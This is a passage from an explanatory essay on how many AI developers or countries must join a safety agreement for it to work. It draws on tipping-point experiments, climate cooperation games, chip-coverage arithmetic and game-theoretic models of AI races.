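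For accelerating returns, a better remedy is an agreement that everyone contributes or nobody does. Oliver and colleagues imagined homeowners who need $100,000 for a lawyer to stop the city from closing their school. One of them, Jones, would lose $30,000 if the school closed. If he gives the first $10,000, he raises the chance of success by only 1.56 percentage points, which is worth $468 to him. He would need $641,026 at stake to make the gift worthwhile. But if the others have promised the remaining $90,000 on condition that he pays too, his $10,000 keeps the school open, and the gift is worthwhile if he has more than $10,000 at stake.

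Such an agreement solves the problem of going first, but it also has to stop people from breaking their promises. Oliver and colleagues mention refunds, outside enforcement and strong trust as possible ways to do this. A refund could return money that an AI developer paid into a joint fund, but it could not bring back customers the developer lost by delaying a release.

### The experiment behind the 25 percent figure

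*Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?*, a later review by Oliver and Marwell, found that most papers citing their theory did so gratuitously or took a single point from it. The claim that a committed minority of 25 percent can change a whole group can be cited in a similar way. It comes from an experiment by Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), reported in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*.

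The experiment in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) divided 194 people recruited online into ten groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw the same picture of a face. In each round, people were paired at random and each typed a name for the face. According to the paper's *Supplementary Materials*, partners each won 10 cents if their names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Participants saw only their own partner's answer, but each group soon settled on one name.

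Confederates of the researchers then began typing a different name and never gave it up. In five groups they made up 21 percent or less of the participants. All five attempts failed, and by the end only 6 percent of the ordinary participants, on average, were using the new name. In the other five groups the confederates made up 25 to 31 percent, and most of the ordinary participants switched each time. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

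The experiment is good evidence that tipping points exist, because the researchers varied the size of the minority directly. But the Annenberg School for Communication announced it under a much broader title, *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*. Centola and colleagues wrote that they did not expect 25 percent to be a universal value. *Indirect tipping* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents, cites estimates ranging from 0.3 percent for some linguistic, political and social changes to 40 percent for women's representation in leadership.

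The figure is below one half because of how people form expectations. In the researchers' model, each person uses the name they have met most often in their last 12 or so interactions. Someone who happens to meet several confederates in a row will switch for a while, which makes the new name more common for everyone else. Longer memories reduce the influence of such runs, and with a memory of 100 interactions, the critical mass in the simulations rises to 40 percent. A company that can see what all its rivals are doing would have little reason to react to a chance run of encounters.

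The more important difference is that neither name was better or more expensive than the other. Once most of the group had switched, an ordinary participant could switch at no cost and earn more money. An AI developer that adopts a testing standard still has to pay for the tests, even after everyone else has adopted it. In the original security example, the tenth developer would not join even if the other nine were committed, because it would still lose 3 by joining. With the shared reports, if three of the ten developers were committed, a fourth would not join because it would lose 1.2.

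The researchers also simulated unequal payoffs. A minority could still succeed when the established name paid twice as much as the new one, and a minority of less than 10 percent was enough when the new name paid twice as much. But players earned these payoffs only by matching a partner. Nobody in the naming game gains by being the only person to use a name, whereas an AI developer can profit from being the only careless one. The confederates also had no money at stake, but a company that holds out for a standard bears the expense of its commitment until others follow.

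### Tipping points in coverage

An informal model from 2026 applies this reasoning to an international agreement on AI and measures participation by coverage. Its author reports having no formal training in game theory and used AI to check the calculations. But the algebra is simple, so readers can easily see which assumptions matter.

A developer outside the agreement gets 0. A member that follows the rules gets

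*V*₀ + Δ*V* · *c* − *C* − *p* · *F*.

Here *V*₀ is what membership is worth at zero coverage, and Δ*V* is how much more it is worth at full coverage. Coverage, *c*, is the share of advanced AI capacity that is inside the agreement and credibly verified. Following the rules costs *C*. Because inspectors make mistakes, an honest member also has a probability *p* of suffering a penalty *F*. Setting the whole expression to 0 gives the coverage at which joining breaks even:

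*c*\* = (*C* + *p* · *F* − *V*₀) / Δ*V*.

The example uses *V*₀ = 0, Δ*V* = 0.80, *C* = 0.20, *p* = 0.06 and *F* = 1.46, so *c*\* is 0.2876 / 0.80, or about 0.36. An actor does better by joining when coverage is above 36 percent. These values are invented, so 36 percent is not an estimate for any real agreement. It also doesn't measure how much coverage would prevent the harm.

If compliance becomes more expensive and everything else stays the same, *c*\* rises quickly:

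| Cost of following the rules (*C*) | Coverage needed (*c*\*) |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 0.60 | 0.86 |

Each 0.10 increase in the cost of compliance raises the coverage needed by 12.5 percentage points. An agreement with 60 percent coverage is well above the tipping point at a cost of 0.20 but slightly below it at 0.40. At costs above about 0.71, an actor does better by staying out even at full coverage.

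In this model, penalties have to be large enough to deter members from secretly breaking the rules, and at a cost of 0.40 the penalty of 1.46 is already slightly too small. But larger penalties also raise *c*\*, because honest members are sometimes penalized by mistake. Halving the rate of mistakes in the original example lowers *c*\* from 0.36 to 0.30.

The model assumes that each extra point of coverage adds the same value, and the tipping point is sensitive to this assumption. With costs and the value of full coverage (0.80) unchanged, the tipping point rises from 0.36 to 0.60 if value accelerates, growing with the square of coverage. If value decelerates, growing with the square root of coverage, the tipping point falls to 0.13.

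A straight line also rules out a second crossing. Granovetter's example was a restaurant that people avoid both when it is nearly empty and when it is so full that they would have to wait. A safety certificate might likewise attract customers while only some developers have it, but not once nearly all do. Participation would then grow past the tipping point but stop before every developer had joined.

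Setting the outsider's payoff at 0 is an even stronger assumption, because it leaves out free-riding. If outsiders received half the value that coverage adds for members, joining would break even at 72 percent coverage instead of 36 percent. If they received all of it, there would be no tipping point, because greater coverage would raise the payoffs from joining and staying out equally.

Finally, the model covers one developer at a time, while a real agreement needs several developers with different costs to join. Suppose five developers each have 20 percent of the world's capacity, and each counts its own capacity when it works out what joining is worth. If compliance costs each of them 0.20, nobody joins first, because membership at 20 percent coverage is worth only 0.16. But if their costs are 0.05, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35, the developer with the lowest cost joins first, which makes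 joining worthwhile for the second, and so on until all five have joined. This happens even though their average cost is 0.25, higher than in the group where nobody joined.

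## How much coverage is enough to stop the harm

An agreement can grow past its tipping point and still leave out enough developers for the harm to happen. How many developers can safely stay outside depends on how their risks combine.

### Sums, weakest links and first builders

For some harms, the total is the sum of what each organization causes. Suppose ten government agencies use AI to assess claims for benefits, and each wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year because nobody checks the results. If eight agencies introduce a human review that catches these errors, 8,000 more people a year get their benefits, while 2,000 are still wrongly refused. Each agency that joins prevents as much harm as the one before, so there is no threshold. How much coverage is enough depends on how much harm people are willing to accept.

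The situation is different if any one of several developers might cause a disaster. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing one. The chance that none does is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so the total risk is about 40 percent. If eight developers eliminate their risk, the total falls to 1 − 0.95², or about 10 percent.

| Careless developers | Chance of at least one disaster |
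|---|---|
| 10 | 40% |
| 8 | 34% |
| 6 | 26% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 1 | 5% |

The first developer to become careful lowers the total risk by only about 3 percentage points, because one of the other nine might still cause a disaster. The last one lowers it by 5. If the public accepts a 10 percent risk, eight careful developers are enough, but a limit of 1 percent requires all ten.

Developers may also differ in how dangerous they are. If the leading developer had a 25 percent chance of causing a disaster and the other nine had 2 percent each, the total risk would be about 37 percent. Eliminating the risk from all nine smaller developers would lower the total to 25 percent, while eliminating only the leader's would lower it to about 17 percent.

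The risks may not be independent either, because developers often use similar methods. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a popular training method produces a dangerous system, and that any developer using it without proper tests would then cause a disaster. If ten developers use the method, the total risk is 5 percent whether all of them skip the tests or only one does, so having eight of the ten test properly would not reduce it.

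This is a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful actor. Theft can work the same way. If ten developers hold equally dangerous models, thieves need to steal only one, and will probably target the developer with the worst security.

Open-weight models have turned some kinds of misuse into weakest-link problems. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download, run and modify them. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 test of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the company Z.ai. The model turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Even if every developer of closed models, whose weights are private, refused to help with such attacks,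 an attacker could still use GLM 5.3.

The danger could also come from whoever first builds a certain kind of system. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of an institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that a single incautious project outside an agreement could undo the caution of every member. If so, the harm prevented is not proportional to coverage, and an agreement that covers 80 percent of developers may only delay the harm.

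### The time a partial pause buys

If the harm occurs as soon as one developer builds a dangerous system, the delay depends on which developers pause. Suppose five developers would take 24, 27, 30, 36 and 48 months to build such a system if nobody paused.

| Developers that pause | First to build the system | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, in month 27 | 3 months |
| A and B | C, in month 30 | 6 months |
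| A, B and C | D, in month 36 | 12 months |
| A, B, C and D | E, in month 48 | 24 months |
| B, C, D and E | A, in month 24 | None |

The last two rows both have four members out of five, but one group gains two years and the other gains nothing.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates such delays for real countries. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The estimates are based on a comparison of countries' models by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI. Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, add that nobody knows how long it would take to get from today's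 best models to superintelligence.

Both figures assume that the developers still working would continue at their usual pace. They might slow down because they could no longer learn from the leaders' newest models, or speed up if researchers joined them from the countries that had paused. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects that even a few such moves could make a large difference, since relatively few people can advance the most capable models.

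A more recent comparison is the gap between closed and open-weight models. This differs from the gap between the United States and China, but Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models. The researcher Sebastian Raschka counts the days between each open-weight model's release and the release of the first publicly available closed model to match its score. According to HeadTopics' Japanese summary, *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind at its release, but the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release.

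Other measurements of the gap vary by ability. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months between January and May 2026. For cyberattack skills, it found a gap of six to seven months in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

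The measured gap also depends on the kind of test. *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 sets of tests and found that open models trailed the leaders by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers of open models may have trained them on the public questions, which would make them look closer to the leaders than they are.

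The six-month estimate for a US pause is therefore about twice Raschka's figure for general ability and close to the figures for cyberattacks. The true delay could be longer than any of these gaps, for two reasons. The gaps leave out stronger models that companies use internally but have not released. And a developer that is catching up can copy methods that already worked, but once it has caught up, it has to find the next ones itself.

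For some harms, a lead of a few months may be enough. Suppose a new model can find flaws in widely used software, and defenders need four months to fix them. If the developers that restrict access to such models are six months ahead of everyone else, defenders can finish before attackers get the same ability. A three-month lead would be too short. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that run on consumer graphics chips match the best models from a year or less earlier, so even a long lead over other companies gives only limited protection against individuals.

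Scher and colleagues write that a pause of about five years might substantially reduce the risk from superintelligence but might not be enough, and they propose preparing for one that could last decades. By that standard, the couple of years gained from a US–China pause without enforcement elsewhere would be far too little.

A partial pause could even increase the danger. In the five-developer example, suppose that A's new system would have a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, while C, which tests less, would have a 30 percent chance with its own. If A and B pause and C builds the system instead, it arrives six months later but with six times the risk. The MIRI Technical Governance Team acknowledges that under partial adoption, responsible actors would slow down while reckless ones raced ahead, but it argues that a coalition that controls the supply of advanced chips could hold the outsiders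 back. The coverage needed would then depend on the members' power over outsiders as well as their own restraint.

### States, computing power or months

In 2026, twenty countries and the European Union called for human control of AI, but the United States, China and India did not join them. Scher and colleagues point out that most frontier AI development is centred in the United States and China. An agreement between those two countries alone would therefore cover more of it than the 2026 call did.

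How much a missing country matters depends on the harm. India's absence may make little difference to when someone first builds a superintelligent system, but it makes a large difference to harms that add up with use, such as wrongful refusals of benefits, because India has more people than any other country. The EU would matter more to an agreement to restrict chips than its share of AI development suggests, because the only company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips is Dutch.

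When the danger comes from training very large models, computing power is a better measure of coverage than the number of states. But covering a high share of computing power can still be too little because, as Scher and colleagues argue, the risk depends on the number of chips outside the agreement rather than their share of all chips. Similarly, in Schelling's harbour, the number of boats on the water mattered.

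Suppose training a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips, and the world has 10 million. An agreement has to cover more than 99 percent of the world's chips to keep outsiders below 100,000. If the world's total doubles, the agreement has to cover more than 99.5 percent.

The number of chips needed would also fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation required to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year because training methods improve. The table shows how that would change the required coverage in this example.

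| | Chips needed to train the system | Coverage needed with 10 million chips | Coverage needed with 20 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100,000 | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| After one year | 33,000 | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| After two years | 11,000 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

An agreement that is sufficient when countries sign it could therefore become insufficient later, even if no country leaves. This is one reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods and require monitoring of any group of chips worth more than about $500,000.

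Much lower coverage could be enough if the outside chips were scattered. Twenty outsiders with 50,000 chips each would have a million between them, or 10 percent of the original total. None could train the system alone, so 90 percent coverage would work unless some of them pooled their chips. But a developer in a country outside the agreement can rent chips in a member country and use them over the internet, so counting chips by location overstates coverage unless the members check who is using them.

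When the danger comes from whoever builds a system first, the members' lead in months comes closest to measuring what matters, because it shows how soon the best outsider could replace them. It is also the hardest to measure. Inspectors can count chips, but estimates of the gap between open and closed models range from about three months to ten.

### What people do when the threshold is known

In all these examples, everyone knows how much coverage is enough. Experiments on climate cooperation have tested whether groups reach a threshold when they know where it is, and what happens when they don't know.

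The basic game comes from *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008). Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps the rest of their money. If it doesn't, they lose everything with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the version.

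When the risk of loss is 90 percent, cooperation is worthwhile. If each player gives €20, each keeps €20 for certain. If nobody gives anything, each has only a 10 percent chance of keeping €40, which is worth €4 on average. Both outcomes are equilibria. If the other five have given €100 in total, the sixth does better by giving the last €20 than by risking €40. But if the others give nothing, one player cannot reach €120 alone and would waste any money they gave.

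Even at this level of risk, only about half of the groups reached the target. But the result depends heavily on the setting. Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues ran the same game with visitors to a fair in Barcelona (*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, 2018), and every group reached the target. Their players gave more than necessary in the early rounds and stopped giving once the target was safe. In the original experiment, players tended to fall behind, and the successful groups had to catch up at the end.

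It isn't clear why the results differed so much, but either of two differences between the experiments could have mattered. The Barcelona players came from the general public, and the organisers promised to spend the fund on planting trees nearby, while the fund in the original experiment paid for a newspaper advertisement about the climate.

In some of the Barcelona groups, players started with unequal amounts of money, from €20 to €60. The richest players gave the most in euros but only about 47 percent of what they had, while the poorest gave about 71 percent. Olson expected large members to carry a disproportionate share of the burden, but here the poorest players carried the most relative to their means. If AI developers behaved the same way, a group could reach its threshold by relying on members that are barely able to take part.

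### What people do when the threshold is uncertain

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested whether groups could still cooperate without knowing the threshold. They put 400 German students into 40 groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten poker chips that cost €0.10 each and ten more that cost €1 each. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. But if the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15.

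Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, neither of which was binding. Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold was 150 chips, 18 avoided the loss. Ten of the 20 knew the size of the loss only as a range, from €10 to €20, and all ten avoided it.

In the other 20 groups, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerised spinning wheel picked it after everyone had contributed. None of these groups avoided the loss. Sixteen had contributed so little that failure was certain, and the other four had at least an 80 percent chance of failing. In the version where only the threshold was uncertain, groups proposed an average target of 166 chips, pledged about 158 and contributed 77.

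A student's private gain from buying one more chip explains much of this. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of *w* chips, each extra chip within that range reduces the chance of failure by 1/*w*. This is worth €15/*w* to the buyer, in addition to the usual €0.05. An expensive chip is therefore worth its price to the buyer if

0.05 + 15/*w* ≥ 1,

which means that *w* can be at most about 15.8.

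With a range of 100 chips, each €1 spent returns €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to the whole group of ten, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. With a range narrower than 15.8 chips, a student who expects the others to do their part gains by doing the same.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with narrower ranges. The table shows the value to the buyer when the group's total has already reached the range.

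| Possible thresholds | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Success disappeared when the range widened from 10 chips to 20, as the formula predicts. In the 145–155 version, the six groups that could have failed still had at least a 30 percent chance of success. The results in the first and last rows match those in the 2012 paper, so the two papers probably share those groups and do not provide separate evidence.

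The students contributed more than the theory predicted. To the right of the dividing line, a purely self-interested student would contribute nothing, but many bought all ten of their cheap chips. This was not enough to help, because ten students who each buy ten cheap chips reach only 100, the bottom of the widest range.

The same reasoning applies when the coverage threshold is uncertain. If nobody knows whether 60 or 100 percent coverage would prevent a disaster, a developer with a small share of the industry can tell itself that its choice will probably make no difference. A precise estimate would make that harder to believe. Agreeing that the disaster would be terrible is less useful, since uncertainty about the size of the loss had no significant effect on the students.

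### Warnings that arrive midway

A threshold may become clearer as people approach it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether a warning halfway through a version of the Milinski game would rescue cooperation. The 240 players, recruited at an Australian university, had $40 each and lost 90 percent of their remaining money if they missed the threshold. They made non-binding proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds.

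Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120. For the other 30, it was equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $240. Before the sixth round, ten of these groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and another ten learned that it was between $108 and $132. They had not known that a warning would come.

To compare the groups fairly, Hurlstone and colleagues counted how many had contributed at least $120, the average threshold in every version. They also calculated each group's chance of success given the range of possible thresholds it faced.

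| What the group knew | Average total | Groups that reached $120 | Average chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119.00 | 90% | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101.40 | 30% | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 | $109.40 | 40% | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 | $124.20 | 70% | 61% |

The wider warning made little difference. Groups given the narrower warning contributed significantly more than groups given no warning. They also reached $120 more often, 70 percent of the time compared with 30 percent, but with only ten groups of each kind, that difference was not statistically significant.

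The fall from 90 to 30 percent looks like a collapse of cooperation, but most of it may not be. With a range of $0 to $240, a perfectly cooperative group would not aim for $120. If *Q* is the group's total contribution, the amount it can expect to keep is

(240 − *Q*) × (0.1 + 0.9*Q*/240).

The first factor is the money left over, and the second is the average share of it that the group keeps. Their product is largest when *Q* is $106.67, which gives a 44 percent chance of success. The groups contributed $101.40 on average and had a 42 percent chance, so they did almost as well as they could have. In Hurlstone and colleagues' model, self-interested players would have contributed only $11.42 in total.

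The groups that received a warning fell further short of what they could have achieved. After the narrower warning, the best plan was to contribute $132, which guaranteed success. That was $22 per player, only $2 more than an equal share of $120, but just two of the ten groups did it. After the wider warning, the best plan was to contribute $156, and no group did.

So most groups didn't take the opportunity the warning created. The Barrett and Dannenberg experiments are stronger evidence that uncertainty destroys cooperation, because their groups would have done best by contributing enough to be certain of success but usually contributed about half that amount.

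For AI, tests for dangerous abilities could provide this kind of warning if they showed fairly precisely how close the danger is, and early enough for developers to respond. But Scher and colleagues argue that no reliable method can predict when AI systems will develop dangerous abilities. Progress can also jump, and a warning system that relied on steady trends would have missed the jump that came with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this one invention reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress.

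Barrett and Dannenberg raise similar concerns about climate warnings, which can be false or come too late for countries to do much except adapt. They conclude that when a threshold is too uncertain to frighten countries into cooperating, an agreement has to create its own penalties, such as trade restrictions on countries that stay out.

### From small games to states and companies

The percentages from these experiments are not estimates of how often a treaty would succeed. The players were mostly students playing for small sums. In the Australian experiment they earned an average of $20.15, including $10 for turning up. The Barcelona games took about 82 seconds of decision time. A government or company board has months to decide and many more people to satisfy, and it could lose billions from a bad decision.

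In some ways, the games probably make cooperation look harder than it is. The players could not sign a binding contract or punish anyone who broke a pledge. States can write penalties into a treaty, and companies may face lawsuits if they break a formal agreement.

In other ways, the games are too easy. A player who contributes nothing keeps some money but takes none from the others, so the games have free-riding without undercutting. Players also see exactly what the others have contributed. And generous players can make up for selfish ones, whereas careful AI developers cannot make up for one that builds a dangerous system. If one of the six players in the Milinski game gives nothing, the other five can still reach €120 by giving €24 each.

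The games also have a single cutoff, whereas more coverage may reduce the risk from AI gradually. *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* (Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2016) found that the way risk falls as contributions rise strongly affects whether cooperation is feasible. The games' results therefore apply best to harms that a definite level of coverage would prevent, if such harms exist.

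Finally, the players in the uncertainty experiments all had the same resources. AI developers differ greatly in size, which could make an uncertain threshold less of an obstacle. Suppose the coverage needed to prevent a disaster is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 100 percent, and coverage is already at 60. The disaster would cost each developer 10, and joining costs 1. A developer with 20 percent of the industry would cut the chance of disaster by 50 percentage points if it joined, which is worth 5 to it, so it joins. One with 2 percent would cut the chance by only 5 percentage points, which is worth 0.5, so it stays out. If the threshold turns out to be close to 100 percent, the agreement will fail unless the small developers have another reason to join.

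## Careful and careless developers in models of AI races

In models of AI races, unlike in the climate games, a careless developer can undercut a careful one by winning a prize the careful one would otherwise have won. Most of these models explain only when developers race, but we can often work out from their assumptions how many must hold back.

### Skill, safety and the number of teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of how careful the losers were.

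A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But the team also becomes more likely to cause a disaster in the races it would have won anyway. This costs *ε*/*n*, because it wins one race in *n*. The gain and the cost balance when

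*s* = *µ* / (*en*),

and teams choose full safety if this comes to 1 or more. A team in a large field seldom wins, so it has little to lose by making its own victory more dangerous. With *µ* and *e* both at 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to zero and 60 percent.

The higher *µ* is, the more the race depends on skill rather than risk-taking. When *µ* is 1, the least skilled team can catch up with a fully careful team of the highest skill by dropping every precaution, but when *µ* is 10, doing so closes only a tenth of the gap. The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with enmity set to 1.

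| *µ* | Teams | Risk if nobody knows any team's skill | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

In every case modelled, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

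More teams usually mean more risk, but not when *µ* is 10 and each team knows only its own skill. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

### If only some teams are careful

In this model every team follows the same rule, so it has no careful group facing careless outsiders. But suppose some of five teams commit themselves to full safety, and the rest choose whatever level suits them best. With *µ* and *e* at 1 and nobody's skill known, the model then gives these results:

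| Careful teams | Risk of disaster | Payoff to each careful team | Payoff to each other team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | – | 0.04 |
| 1 | 75% | less than 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 66% | less than 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 23% | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0% | 0.20 | – |

The viability threshold is four careful teams, the smallest number at which each does better than if nobody were careful. Each careful team gets 0.03 when there are three and 0.10 when there are four, compared with 0.04 when nobody is careful. But a careful team always gains by leaving the group, so the group needs something to keep its members from leaving.

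In this model, when four teams are careful, the fifth wins 59 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent in a race among equals. The risk still falls substantially because the fifth team also becomes more careful. It chooses a safety level of 0.61 instead of 0.2, since it can beat careful rivals without taking such large risks.

The threshold also falls as skill matters more, because careful teams then win more often. It is four when *µ* is 1, three when *µ* is 2 and two when *µ* is 3.

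*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study a pledge by competitors to give their profits to good causes if they win. The pledge takes effect only once every competitor has signed. If the winner gives away everything, it is no better off than the losers, so no competitor has a reason to cut safety.

Whether firms sign the pledge depends on how bad they consider the donation compared with a disaster. In a race with *µ* at 2 and enmity at 0.5, where firms will later learn each other's skill, the formula of Bova and colleagues implies that two firms would sign if they considered the donation up to 42 percent as bad as a disaster. Five firms would sign at up to 67 percent, because their race is more dangerous and they have less to lose by ending it. A firm that already knows it can win at full safety would be worse off signing, but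 in that case the race is safe without the pledge.

### Developers that copy whoever earns most

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers that race each other. Those that earn less tend to copy those that earn more instead of calculating their best strategy. An unsafe developer works *s* times as fast as a safe one and avoids the cost of precautions. The first to finish takes the prize, and developers that tie share it. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its own earnings.

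Some developers are always safe and some are always unsafe. Others are conditionally safe, meaning they start safe and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round.

If the prize is close and much larger than any other earnings, developers as a group do better when all are safe if

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

This is because unsafe developers get the prize *s* times as quickly but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Safe behaviour spreads through imitation, however, only if

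*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

The 3 is the ratio of an unsafe developer's total winnings to a safe developer's, added up over one safe rival and one unsafe rival. A safe developer wins half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, for a total of half a prize. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, for a total of one and a half.

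With *s* at 1.5, the two risk cutoffs are 33 and 78 percent. Unsafe development spreads and gives developers a higher payoff below 33 percent, and safe development does both above 78 percent. The range between them is a dilemma zone, where unsafe behaviour spreads even though all developers would do better if they were all safe. Up to a risk of 67 percent, a developer gains by being unsafe even against a safe rival. From 67 to 78 percent, it no longer gains, so two safe developers would both stay safe, but unsafe behaviour still spreads through imitation.

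Conditional safety doesn't help in a short race. By the time a conditionally safe developer reacts, its unsafe rival is already ahead.

For *N* developers, the upper cutoff becomes 1 − 1/(*NHs*), where *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. The table shows the effect of adding developers.

| Developers in the race | Dilemma zone | A lone unsafe developer gains if the risk is below | Chance that the race includes an unsafe developer, if 10% of all developers are unsafe |
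|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33–78% | 67% | 19% |
| 5 | 33–94% | 87% | 41% |
| 10 | 33–98% | 93% | 65% |

A larger group is more likely to contain an unsafe developer, and one is enough to beat all the safe ones. Each developer is also more tempted to be unsafe in a larger group, because the only unsafe developer among ten takes the whole prize instead of a tenth of it.

In a short race, the viability threshold is therefore the entire group. Nine safe developers racing against one unsafe developer win none of the prize, which is worse for them than if all ten had been unsafe. This result is harsher than in Armstrong and colleagues' model because here speed alone decides the race, so a careful developer can't win through skill.

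"Better for the group" refers only to the developers' own earnings. At a speed of 1.5, a 30 percent risk of disaster is worth taking by this measure, no matter how much the disaster would harm everyone else.

If the prize is a long way off, earnings along the way matter more and conditional safety becomes useful. In one example where nobody outside the race detects unsafe work, conditionally safe developers have the advantage over unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 25 percent, while developers that are always safe have it only above 64 percent. But in a larger group, conditionally safe developers turn unsafe as soon as anyone does, so a single lapse can make them all unsafe.

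### Pledges and influential developers

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which two developers can pledge beforehand to act safely. The pledge takes effect only if both accept it. If one developer then breaks it, either the other developer or an outside institution slows down the one that broke it. A developer that never pledged faces no such penalty, but developers willing to pledge will act unsafely when they race against it.

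At low risk, most developers in the model race and refuse to make a safety pledge. At intermediate risk, the most successful developers pledge, keep their word and punish those who cheat. At high risk, developers act safely even without a pledge. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive.

The only penalty for refusing to pledge is that the other developer becomes careless. This penalty works between two developers because it falls only on the one that refused. If nine developers became careless because a tenth had refused, they would also undercut one another. Han and colleagues left pledges among more than two developers to future work.

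*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) examines which developers matter most. When every developer competed with the same number of others on a grid, the results hardly changed. When a few developers competed with many others and most competed with only a few, unsafe behaviour became less common and the dilemma zone shrank but did not disappear.

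They then made the most connected developers permanently safe, and many of the others followed. In long races, one such developer in a population of 1,000 was usually enough to make the whole population safe.

This happened because a developer's success was the sum of its earnings from all its races, so well-connected developers earned more and others copied them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of competitors, the benefit almost vanished. The result is a reason to recruit large companies first only if smaller ones imitate them. If smaller companies would instead respond to a large company's caution by taking its customers, the model is of little use for predicting what would happen.

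### Two firms and a shared disaster

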